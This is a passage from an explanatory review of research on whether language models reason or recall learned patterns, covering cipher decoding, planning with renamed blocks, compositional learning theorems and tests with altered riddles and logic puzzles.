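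GPT-4 seems to have used memory as well as step-by-step decoding. With common words and a shift of 13, 55 of 100 answers had at least one wrong letter in the steps but the right word at the end, compared with 34 for a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4 could also go directly from the coded word to the plain one, which could produce the right answer despite errors in the steps. Favoring probable words could also cause errors. A model that has correctly worked out S, T, A, Z may still write STAY.

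Writing out the letters did help, though. When the researchers told GPT-4 to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy dropped to roughly what it was without any steps.

They also translated the task into sequences of numbers, where decoding means subtracting the shift, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. They take this to mean that it had the core abilities the cipher requires. A defender of the recall view could answer that the view predicts this success, because small subtractions are among the most common things in the training text. Both points can hold if GPT-4 had the ability but applied it most reliably in its most practised form.

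### Multiplication and logic puzzles

A model that combines learned pieces can appear to have a general skill as long as the pieces are familiar. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that language models handle multi-step problems this way. They drew each problem as a graph in which every node is an intermediate result. For 7 × 49, the nodes include 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which lead to 343. They hypothesized that a model matches parts of the graph to parts it has seen before and strings them together, rather than learning the procedure that generates the graph.

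GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero for larger numbers. To rule out lack of training as the cause, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it on worked steps did not fix this. The same happened after training on about 41,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house with which pet.

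The direct evidence for matching comes from multiplication and from a third task, choosing numbers from a row to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. In both, the chains of sub-steps behind correct answers had appeared in the training data significantly more often than those behind wrong answers. For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the written working, which is harder to reconcile with systematic calculation. In the logic puzzles, models also often filled in the right value through a faulty step.

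The link between familiar sub-steps and correct answers is a correlation, and a pupil who had practised some sums more than others would show it too. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, because a pupil who had grasped long multiplication could at least attempt a bigger sum. However, the models tested all predate reasoning models. Dziri and colleagues' theoretical argument that errors accumulate also assumes that a model seldom recovers from a mistake. That assumption is less likely to hold for a model that goes back over its own chain of thought.

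### Approximate retrieval and the renamed blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, put the view more bluntly in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), calling what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model mixes material from many sources, so it can produce text nobody has written before and can also get a well-known text wrong. On this account, novel text is not evidence of reasoning, so many impressive examples do not show that language models reason.

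He draws a comparison with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who were asked it may have had to work out an answer, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has read lists of interview questions. Language models have been trained on such lists.

Kambhampati's group tested this with Blocks World, a standard exercise for planning programs. Suppose block A sits on block B, block C stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. A hand can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it, so it must lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and stack it on C. GPT-4 produced correct plans for 30% of such problems. The group then replaced the names of the actions and objects, so that "stack" might become a meaningless string, but kept the rules the same. This surface change doesn't affect conventional planning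 programs. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4's performance "plummeted precipitously", as one would expect if it had been drawing on texts about stacking blocks.

Kambhampati also compared chatbots that solve a puzzle after some prompting to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. When a person who knows the solution keeps telling a chatbot to try again, he argued, the person is steering the chatbot's guesses toward the answer. Much of the conversation about Plato's square is open to this objection.

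A later renaming test had a different result. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. They also made a version of each task that replaced all the names with random strings. The last row of the table shows the results of a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

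| Solver | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | All 360 tasks, renamed | 45 block tasks, ordinary names | 45 block tasks, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 behaved just as Kambhampati would have predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks out of 245 and came within three of the conventional planner, although it wrote considerably more reasoning tokens to do so. (Gemini 3 Pro solved more block tasks after the renaming than before, so differences of three or four tasks probably mean little.)

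Retrieval could still have helped, because Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised the disguised domains. Corrêa and colleagues found that its chain of thought often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. Disguising the domains reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its performance had depended on recognition, the drop should have been larger in the unrecognised domains.

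Renaming the terms in a puzzle can still hurt a model's performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the terms in Blocks World problems, and the share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model attempted every problem. Its additional failures were actions that the rules did not allow at that point and actions written in the wrong form. Errors of form come partly from trouble with unfamiliar notation, so a drop after renaming overstates how much of the planning itself was retrieval.

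### What an effect of frequency can show

The main objection to the recall view is that this evidence is too weak to establish it. If accuracy rises with frequency, learned patterns influence the answer, but the model may still work some of it out. Most people recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards, yet they can still do it backwards by working out each letter. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and they expressly do not claim that models are incapable of the hard ones.

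A model's accuracy on rare cases matters as well as the gap between common and rare ones. GPT-4 scored only 2% on a shift of 2, so there is little success for reasoning to explain. But o1 scored 47% on the least probable hidden messages. Guessing what people usually write wouldn't produce a string of improbable words, so o1 must have worked those messages out largely from the letters in the prompt. Its answers show both the effect of frequency and derivation from the prompt.

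Kambhampati could reply that counting through the alphabet is itself a learned pattern. He also has a stricter standard for reasoning, under which a shortcut counts only if the solver can establish from first principles that it is correct. Corrêa and colleagues' results do not meet that standard, since a separate program had to check the plans, but many competent human planners would not meet it either. Stretching "retrieval" to cover any new combination of learned steps would make the retrieval account as untestable as Phillips's reading of the rectangle. Renaming the blocks was a good test because the results could contradict that account, and for the strongest models they mostly have. The weaker claim that familiar text makes a correct answer more likely has held up much better.

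The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds a more cautious version of this view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She separates performance from competence. A student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution can perform well, but a slightly different problem shows that the student lacks competence. In her AI example, a system answered questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

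Five years earlier Mitchell had remarked that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training, but she no longer puts it that way. She told the interviewer that large language models are "trained on everything", so in a sense they have nothing left to transfer to, and that in a field like mathematics she doesn't know what would count as new to them. This difficulty weakens the recall view as much as it protects it, because nobody can show that a success came from the training data without being able to say what lies outside that data.

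She does not say that models only repeat what they have learned. When asked about the unit distance problem, a geometry problem that AI had recently solved by joining two distant parts of mathematics, she called such a combination creative. It also reminded her of Douglas Lenat's early discovery program, which generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left a human to pick out the few interesting ones. To judge how far the comparison holds, she would want to know how many wrong paths the model tried and how it recognised the right one.

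## The view that chatbots combine learned steps into new solutions

A solution can be new even if every step in it is familiar. A pupil who has learned to subtract a number from both sides of an equation, and to divide both sides by a number, can solve equations that no textbook contains. Dziri and colleagues described language models as stringing together pieces from their training data, and saw this as a weakness. On the third view, much of that description is right, but a model that correctly joins sound pieces has still worked out an answer that nobody gave it. Human proofs also consist largely of standard steps, so the view could also apply to the open problems that AI has solved.

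### Few steps, many solutions

Suppose a type of puzzle always takes ten stages, and at each stage the work can be in one of three states. Every state links to every state of the next stage, so each of the nine gaps between stages has 3 × 3 = 9 links, for a total of 81. A complete solution consists of one state from each stage, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 solutions.

Nine well-chosen solutions are enough to show every link, since each solution shows one link in every gap. Even fifty solutions picked at random will, on average, contain all the links needed for more than 97% of the 59,049 solutions. A model that learned the links from those fifty could write tens of thousands of solutions that were not in its training data, while recall could account for at most fifty of the solutions it wrote.

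The saving requires that the next step depend only on the current state. If it depended on the last two states, the model would have to learn 216 sequences of three states instead of 81 links. If it depended on the whole history, the model would have to learn all 59,049 solutions separately. The toy case also treats every path as a solution, whereas in a real puzzle only a few paths lead to the answer and the solver has to find one of them.

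*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each task is a sequence of *T* operations, with *D* possibilities for each operation, training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to *D* can in principle be enough for a model to perform all *D*ᵀ tasks.

### The graph of short contexts

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, apply the same counting to text. They assume that the valid next tokens depend only on the last *c* tokens. They then draw a de Bruijn graph, which has a node for every possible run of *c* tokens and an edge wherever adding one token and dropping the oldest turns one run into another. For example, if the only tokens are 0 and 1 and *c* is 4, adding a 1 to 0110 leads to 1101. To make sure that every chain of thought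 ends, they put the nodes in order, keep only the edges that lead forwards, and mark some nodes as starts and others as answers. A chain of thought is then a path from a start to an answer.

They prove three theorems about such graphs. The first limits how many examples are needed. Let |*E*| be the number of edges, and let each example be a path picked at random. On average, at most |*E*|/*ε* examples are needed to include every edge of a fraction 1 − *ε* of all paths. An edge that lies on a fraction *q* of the paths takes about 1/*q* examples to appear, so rare edges appear late, but few paths need them. For the toy case, with *ε* = 0.05, the limit is 81/0.05 = 1,620 examples, which is far more than the puzzle needs but under 3% of its solutions.

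The second theorem shows that the edges can be vanishingly few compared with the paths. With *V* different tokens and a suitable ordering of the nodes,

|*E*| ≤ *V*ᶜ(*V* + 1)/2, while the number of paths is at least the sum of C(*V* − 2*m*, *t*)ᶜ for *t* from 0 to *V* − 2*m*.

Here C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* things from *n*, and *m* is a whole number that sets how many starts and answers the graph may have. For *V* = 20, *c* = 2 and *m* = 2, this gives at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths.

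According to the third theorem, short examples can be enough. In the same graphs, paths of at most 2*c* + 1 steps together include every edge, while the longest path has at least *c*(*V* − 2*m* + 1) steps. With the same numbers as before, examples of up to 5 steps include every edge of a graph whose longest path has at least 34 steps.

The theorems describe what the examples contain, but a model might still fail to learn it. So Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on paths from graphs with randomly ordered nodes. The number of examples the transformers needed grew in proportion to the number of edges. After training on as little as one part in 10¹¹ of the paths, they could reproduce over 95% of them. A path counted as reproduced if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely,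 which is a fairly weak standard. The result rules out recall of whole paths, but it doesn't show that a model would pick the one path that answers a particular question.

Another of their experiments shows a limit to this result. They divided each path into blocks and relabelled the tokens by a fixed scheme that differed from block to block. This hid the underlying structure without changing it. The transformers then needed many more examples, in line with the larger number of edges in the relabelled text. The models had learned the visible transitions instead of the simpler underlying rule.

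### An equation solved with and without written states

For a more realistic test, Nadgir and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to solve equations. One of their examples is

−4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122.

The solution takes four operations. Subtracting 10 from both sides gives −4(2*x* + 13) = −132, and dividing by −4 gives 2*x* + 13 = 33. Subtracting 13 leaves 2*x* = 20, and dividing by 2 gives *x* = 10.

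One version of the model learned to write the current equation after every operation. Another learned to write only the operations (subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2) and then the answer. A third gave the answer with no steps. The current equation is a state, meaning that a reader can forget everything before it, so the first version can choose its next operation from the last line alone. The second has to work from the original equation and every operation so far.

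The researchers also interfered with the models' work. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, because it affects both sides equally, but the model has to undo it. In the example, after the first subtraction, the model that wrote states turned −4(2*x* + 13) = −132 into −4(2*x* + 13) + 5 = −127. It then subtracted 5 and went on to reach the right answer.

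| Test | Equation after every operation | Operations only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 97.3% | 58.7% | 56.4% |
| Each operation replaced with probability 0.2 | 33.3% | 47.3% | – |
| Each operation replaced with probability 0.3 | 19.0% | 42.8% | – |

In the undisturbed test, writing a list of operations was barely better than writing nothing. Writing the equation each time accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This held even when the researchers gave the models equal amounts of training text, so the version that wrote the equation trained on only about half as many problems.

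The models' ranking reversed when the researchers disturbed the equations. The model that wrote states usually carried a mistake in one equation into the next. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that problem instead. This is good evidence that the model was working from the last line, which also made it fragile. Some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar equations, since a random division by 5 can leave kinds of fractions that the training problems mostly avoided.

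The other model's resilience is less impressive than it looks, because a model whose answers depend only loosely on its steps loses little when those steps are disturbed. Even without disturbance, 16.6% of its correct answers came after incorrect steps, and with disturbance the share rose as high as 35%. The share never exceeded 3% for the model that wrote states.

A second task, in ordinary language, gave similar results. The model read stories about people moving objects between containers, and had to say where somebody would look for an object or what one person thought another believed. It answered 86.6% of questions correctly when it restated each event and then wrote down the full situation, including people's beliefs, but only 43.8% when it restated each event and noted just the local change. It wrote almost as much in the second case, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit of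 writing down the full situation.

### A spectrum from patterns to steps

Nadgir and colleagues describe pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as "two ends of a spectrum", and a model's place on it depends on how much earlier text it needs to produce each token. A model that needs only a few recent tokens can join learned steps into long new chains, while one that needs the whole text has too many combinations to learn and relies on resemblances between problems. They recommend training on text with a moderate number of written states, to keep some of the accuracy while reducing the fragility.

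Their ends do not exactly match pattern-based and in-context reasoning. A model at the step-by-step end may use only steps from its training data, as a solution template does, but the prompt determines which steps it combines and in what order. The solver that has learned to try every permitted move is this borderline case. On this account, the question of whether it improvises or follows a pattern has no single answer, because it builds a solution it hasn't learned from steps it has.

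The same researchers looked for signs of this structure in larger models. They let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B read only the problem and a short stretch of their own most recent text. With a window about a tenth as long as the average chain of thought, both models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and 80% on MATH-500 (harder mathematics). On GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. Apparently, these models need little of their earlier work beyond the last few lines. But these test sets are public, and a model that remembers a problem's answer also needs little of its earlier text, so the result is weaker evidence of composition than the experiments on newly generated paths and equations.

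### Learning a rule from the prompt

The graph shows how a model could join steps it already has. But an unfamiliar puzzle can also contain a rule of its own, and then the model has to work out the step from the prompt. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's internal numbers. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog". This example is ambiguous because the model was certainly trained on French, so the word pairs may only indicate which known task to perform.

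Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on only made-up functions. Each was a linear function, which multiplies each input number by its own fixed weight and adds up the results. With two inputs, the function might be 3 times the first number minus 2 times the second. The examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2 reveal both weights, which are enough to work out that (4, 1) gives 10. The functions in the study had 20 weights, picked at random for each prompt, so 20 examples are normally enough to determine them.

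The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, reaches zero error after 20 examples. The transformer computed each answer without writing out steps.

The transformer must have learned a method for finding the weights, because memory can't account for its accuracy on new functions. It was trained on 32 million functions, but Garg and colleagues calculated that using even the closest of them in place of a new one would give an error of about 0.2. When they restricted training to 10,000 functions, the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the transformer still did almost as well as before.

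The method worked well when the examples and the question came from different regions, but when the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. An exact procedure would work equally well at any size. The test functions were new, but they were all of one type, and the model had trained only on that type. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn from prompts in this way. Their experiment does show that training a model to predict the next item can produce a general procedure, which takes its data from the prompt and gives answers that were never in the training set. Letter-string analogies, in which the solver infers a rule from an example and applies it to new letters, test chatbots for a similar ability.

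### The case that the reasoning is a mirage

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, also trained models from scratch on artificial data, so they too knew exactly what the data contained. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a chain of thought imitates the chains in the training data and breaks down when a problem departs from them.

The tasks apply two operations to a short string of letters. A letter shift is rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. A rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The model writes the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

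The researchers trained models on three of the four possible pairings: two letter shifts, a letter shift then a rotation, and a rotation then a letter shift. The models got every chain right on new examples of these pairings, but only 0.01% right on the missing pairing, two rotations. They always wrote the first string correctly (for example, PPLA) but almost never the second (PLAP), although their training had included rotation in both positions.

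In a related test, the researchers trained models on letter shifts and rotations in one order only, then tested them on the other order. The models wrote out the steps for the order they had been trained on, so every intermediate string was wrong. Every final answer was still right, because shifts and rotations give the same result in either order.

Other departures from the training data also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, sometimes adding or removing letters to produce four. Models trained on a single number of operations failed on other numbers, and inserting meaningless tokens into the question lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after further training two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same tasks.

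They support their argument with a theorem that a model's error on test problems is at most the sum of its training error, a statistical term, and 2*B*Δ. *B* is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Δ is above one half, this limit exceeds the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out. Problems that combine familiar steps in entirely new ways can have a Δ of 1, so the theorem allows a model to fail on them but doesn't imply that it will.

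### Where the two sets of results conflict

Several of these failures don't contradict the composition view. In one test, the models trained only on letter shifts and then had to perform rotations. They scored zero, but the prompt contained only a label for the rotation, with no explanation, so a perfect reasoner would have failed too. The theorems of Nadgir and colleagues likewise apply only to paths whose edges all appear in training. The two papers' results on meaningless insertions are roughly consistent, since such insertions also easily disrupted the equation solver that wrote states.

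The models' failure on the missing pairing conflicts with the view that they combine learned steps. Each model had practised every operation in each position, and the correct next step depended only on the string just written and the remaining operation, so a model that combined steps should have succeeded.

A likely reason for its failure is that a model trained on only three pairings doesn't need to learn the separate steps. It can do equally well in training by learning one rule for each pairing and applying it to the original string. Here two rules are enough, because two letter shifts restore the original and the two mixed pairings have the same result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the letter shift with reversing the string, the mixed pairings gave different results, but the models still completed fewer than 10% of the chains for a missing pairing. With thousands of combinations,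 learning a rule for each would be much harder than learning the steps.

An older experiment fits this explanation. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, used sequences of five operations with five choices at each position, one of which was to do nothing. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. Transformers trained on between 30 and 100 of them, with every intermediate string written out, could perform nearly all the rest. Transformers trained on the operations one at a time could not combine them. Transformers that had to give the final string directly also failed, even after training on 2,000 of the sequences. If an operation always came at the same position in the training sequences, the models failed to use it elsewhere.

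Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a test similar to that of Zhao and colleagues and got a much better result. They further trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B on five operations on strings of symbols, one of which appeared only by itself, never in a multi-step example. On new chains of nine operations, the model still scored between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation they had held back. Pretraining may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the larger pretrained models of Zhao and colleagues failed in the same way as their small ones. The greater variety of combinations in training is a more likely explanation, though nobody has varied only this factor in both set-ups.

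Zhao and colleagues also found the failure easy to repair. Their models could handle the new kind of example after further training in which only about 15 examples in 100,000 were of that kind. The researchers take this as a sign that the models need similar patterns in their training data. It equally suggests that the models already had most of what they needed, since so few examples could hardly have taught them the operations from scratch.

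Studies have found mixed evidence that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, teaches models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewards taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems if it had already studied some chains of two. Without those, it made no progress, even though it had every individual skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with an earlier finding that rewards alone can teach a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) is more favourable. It trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, but excluded every solution built on the form A/B + C. The models could still construct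 solutions of that form from smaller parts they had learned.

Combining learned steps also can't supply a step the chatbot hasn't learned. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that the gains from practice on composed tasks held up when the structure of the problems changed, but were only modest when the problems required a new skill, such as computing in several dimensions or translating a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem.

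## Whether a familiar-looking puzzle triggers the remembered answer

Chatbots sometimes fail on puzzles that require only steps they have already learned. Suppose someone changes a condition in a famous riddle so that the trick disappears and the answer becomes obvious. A chatbot only has to read the new condition to answer correctly. If it gives the famous answer instead, the familiar wording probably triggered it.

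### Riddles with the trick removed

In June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues published a test built on thirty riddles from the internet. Their main example is about a cowboy who arrives in town on Friday and, after a three-day stay, leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the solution is that Monday comes three days after Friday. The pair they tested uses Sunday and a one-night stay instead. In another pair, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas.

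Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while humans got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Judging by the explanations, the models often missed altered riddles because they looked for a trick or a non-literal meaning. They did this in about half of their responses to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for humans, and in 90.8% of their errors on those riddles. Of the humans' errors on real riddles, 57.6% came from taking the question too literally.

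These scores count any answer that logically solves the riddle as correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but found that some riddles had others. For the altered cowboy riddle, they accepted the answer that the horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday. So the models did not score low just because they gave needlessly clever answers that also work. Under the original, stricter scoring, humans got only 36.7% of the real riddles right.

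The comparison with humans is uneven because each participant saw a mix of real and altered riddles, which may have revealed that some questions were straightforward, whereas the models received each item separately. Many altered riddles also keep the closing question "How is that possible?", which suggests a trick even though there is nothing to explain. But the participants read the same question and mostly gave the plain answer.

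The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The second column of the table lists how many of the real riddles each model could complete nearly word for word when given the opening.

| Solver | Riddles completed from memory | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
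| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Humans | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the humans on both kinds of riddle. Its estimated score on the altered riddles, adjusted for differences in riddle difficulty, was 91.1%, and it looked for a trick in about 3% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the real riddles but the worst on the altered ones, and it looked for a trick in about 78% of the altered riddles.

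### When remembering a riddle helps and when it hurts

To check which riddles the models had memorized, Fascendini and colleagues showed them the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it. They chose 40% because, in a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle. Showing 60% left mostly the standard closing question, which a model could guess without having seen that riddle. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim.

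They then compared these scores with the models' answers. When a model's continuation of a riddle was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) closer to the real text, its odds of answering that riddle correctly were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. Starting from the models' average accuracy, this would raise accuracy on the real riddle from 85% to about 89% and lower it on the altered one from 51% to about 44%.

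The opposite directions of the effects matter more than their size. If well-remembered riddles were simply easier, or the models that remembered them were simply better, accuracy should be higher on both versions. A stored answer explains the pattern better because it is right for the original and wrong for the twin. The evidence is still a correlation, since nobody can remove a riddle from a trained model's memory and retest it.

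Remembering a riddle is also not enough to cause the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited equally many riddles, but their scores on the altered versions differ by more than fifty percentage points. Only one of them usually dropped the remembered approach when the conditions no longer fitted it.

Fascendini and colleagues count two different errors as "inventive" reasoning. One is recalling a learned answer, such as that the cowboy's horse is called Friday, whatever day he leaves. The other is inventing a new trick for the altered riddle, which follows a broader template in which riddles always have a trick. Because the study combines these errors, its results are strong evidence of learned patterns in general but not of recall of specific answers.

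### Logic puzzles with changed conditions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2025 with longer puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* contains 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers, many of them trivial. In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a head-on collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

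They tested eleven models and report near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the variants, the six closed models (those whose internal numbers are not public) scored as follows:

| Model | Variants correct, out of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
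| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

The five open models, which were much smaller, ranged from 22.1% for Mistral to 49.7% for Qwen. According to the paper's abstract, models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but the paper gives no scores for human solvers. Its "human" accuracy figures come from people grading the models' answers.

To find out where the reasoning broke down, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 chains of thought from the open models into single steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. They sorted the steps into five categories:

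- A *logically sound step* draws a correct conclusion from a correct premise.
- A *deductive failure* draws a wrong conclusion from a correct premise.
- A *compounded failure* has a wrong premise and a wrong conclusion.
- *Fortuitous correctness* means reaching a correct conclusion from a wrong premise.
- A *declarative statement* only repeats a clue or an earlier finding.

Other labels describe the source of an error, such as a premise that misrepresents the puzzle or carries over an earlier mistake. In the ant puzzle, the claim that each ant has two choices misrepresents the puzzle, and the probability of 3/4 follows from it. About half of the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% were deductive or compounded failures. The most common fault in a premise was that it gave too little evidence for the conclusion.

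These categories describe faulty reasoning in general and don't record whether the wrong answer was the answer to the original puzzle, so the distribution doesn't show how many errors came from memory. The GPT-4o-based automatic grader that applied the categories also agreed with human graders only 71% of the time. The individual transcripts are better evidence of recall than these percentages.

In one transcript, a condemned man must choose between rooms containing fire, armed shooters, and lions that have not eaten for three days. In the classic version the lions have not eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is safe. Models from all three companies still chose the lions, saying that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. That is false, and an odd conclusion to draw from the altered puzzle alone. Someone could reasonably reject the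 variant's official answer, which is the room with the fire because the fire is in a fireplace, but that doesn't justify the models' claim about the lions.

### The same trivial puzzle in unfamiliar words

A low score on altered puzzles could also mean that the altered puzzles are confusing in themselves. Malek and colleagues controlled for this in their 2025 study. They made trivial versions, called "unpuzzles", of 97 famous puzzles, then rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting while keeping the logic. If a model can solve the rewritten version but not the one that resembles the famous puzzle, the resemblance probably misled it.

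One of the puzzles concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a group's remainder after division by 3 in the same way as removing one, so all three remainders shift together. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would both be empty and have equal remainders, so the answer is no.

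The unpuzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so every purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. The rewritten version replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams when they meet. There are 31 fans each of Spurs and Arsenal and 49 of Chelsea.

All ten models in the main test did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3's fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%. About a fifth of the unpuzzle answers from o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wrong and almost identical to the solution of the original puzzle. A correct answer could also reuse reasoning from the original puzzle. In the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 went through the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons ending up the same colour, and answered yes without mentioning that the purple and yellow ones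 could just pair up.

In the separate test with 64 puzzles, all nine models did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. The models could therefore solve some trivial puzzles that they got wrong when the wording was familiar. But the resemblance doesn't explain the whole drop. o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the unpuzzles and 59% on the rewritten versions, so the new wording recovered only a third of the loss. Some rewritten puzzles may still be recognisable, as the football fans version is to anyone who knows the chameleon puzzle, and others may be less obvious than intended. The newer o3 scored 73% on the originals, 75% on the unpuzzles and 80% on the rewritten versions, so it had no loss to recover.

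### Whether the model assumes a typing error

A chatbot might also give the famous answer because it detects the changed condition but treats it as a mistake. This could be reasonable, since someone who types a well-known riddle with one word wrong usually wants the well-known solution, and a chatbot that corrects small slips is more useful than one that takes every word literally.

Some transcripts fit this explanation. In the ant variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". One model explicitly interpreted this as picking a direction at random, then solved the classic puzzle correctly. Marking that response as a failure of reasoning is harsh, because the wording does look like a mistake.

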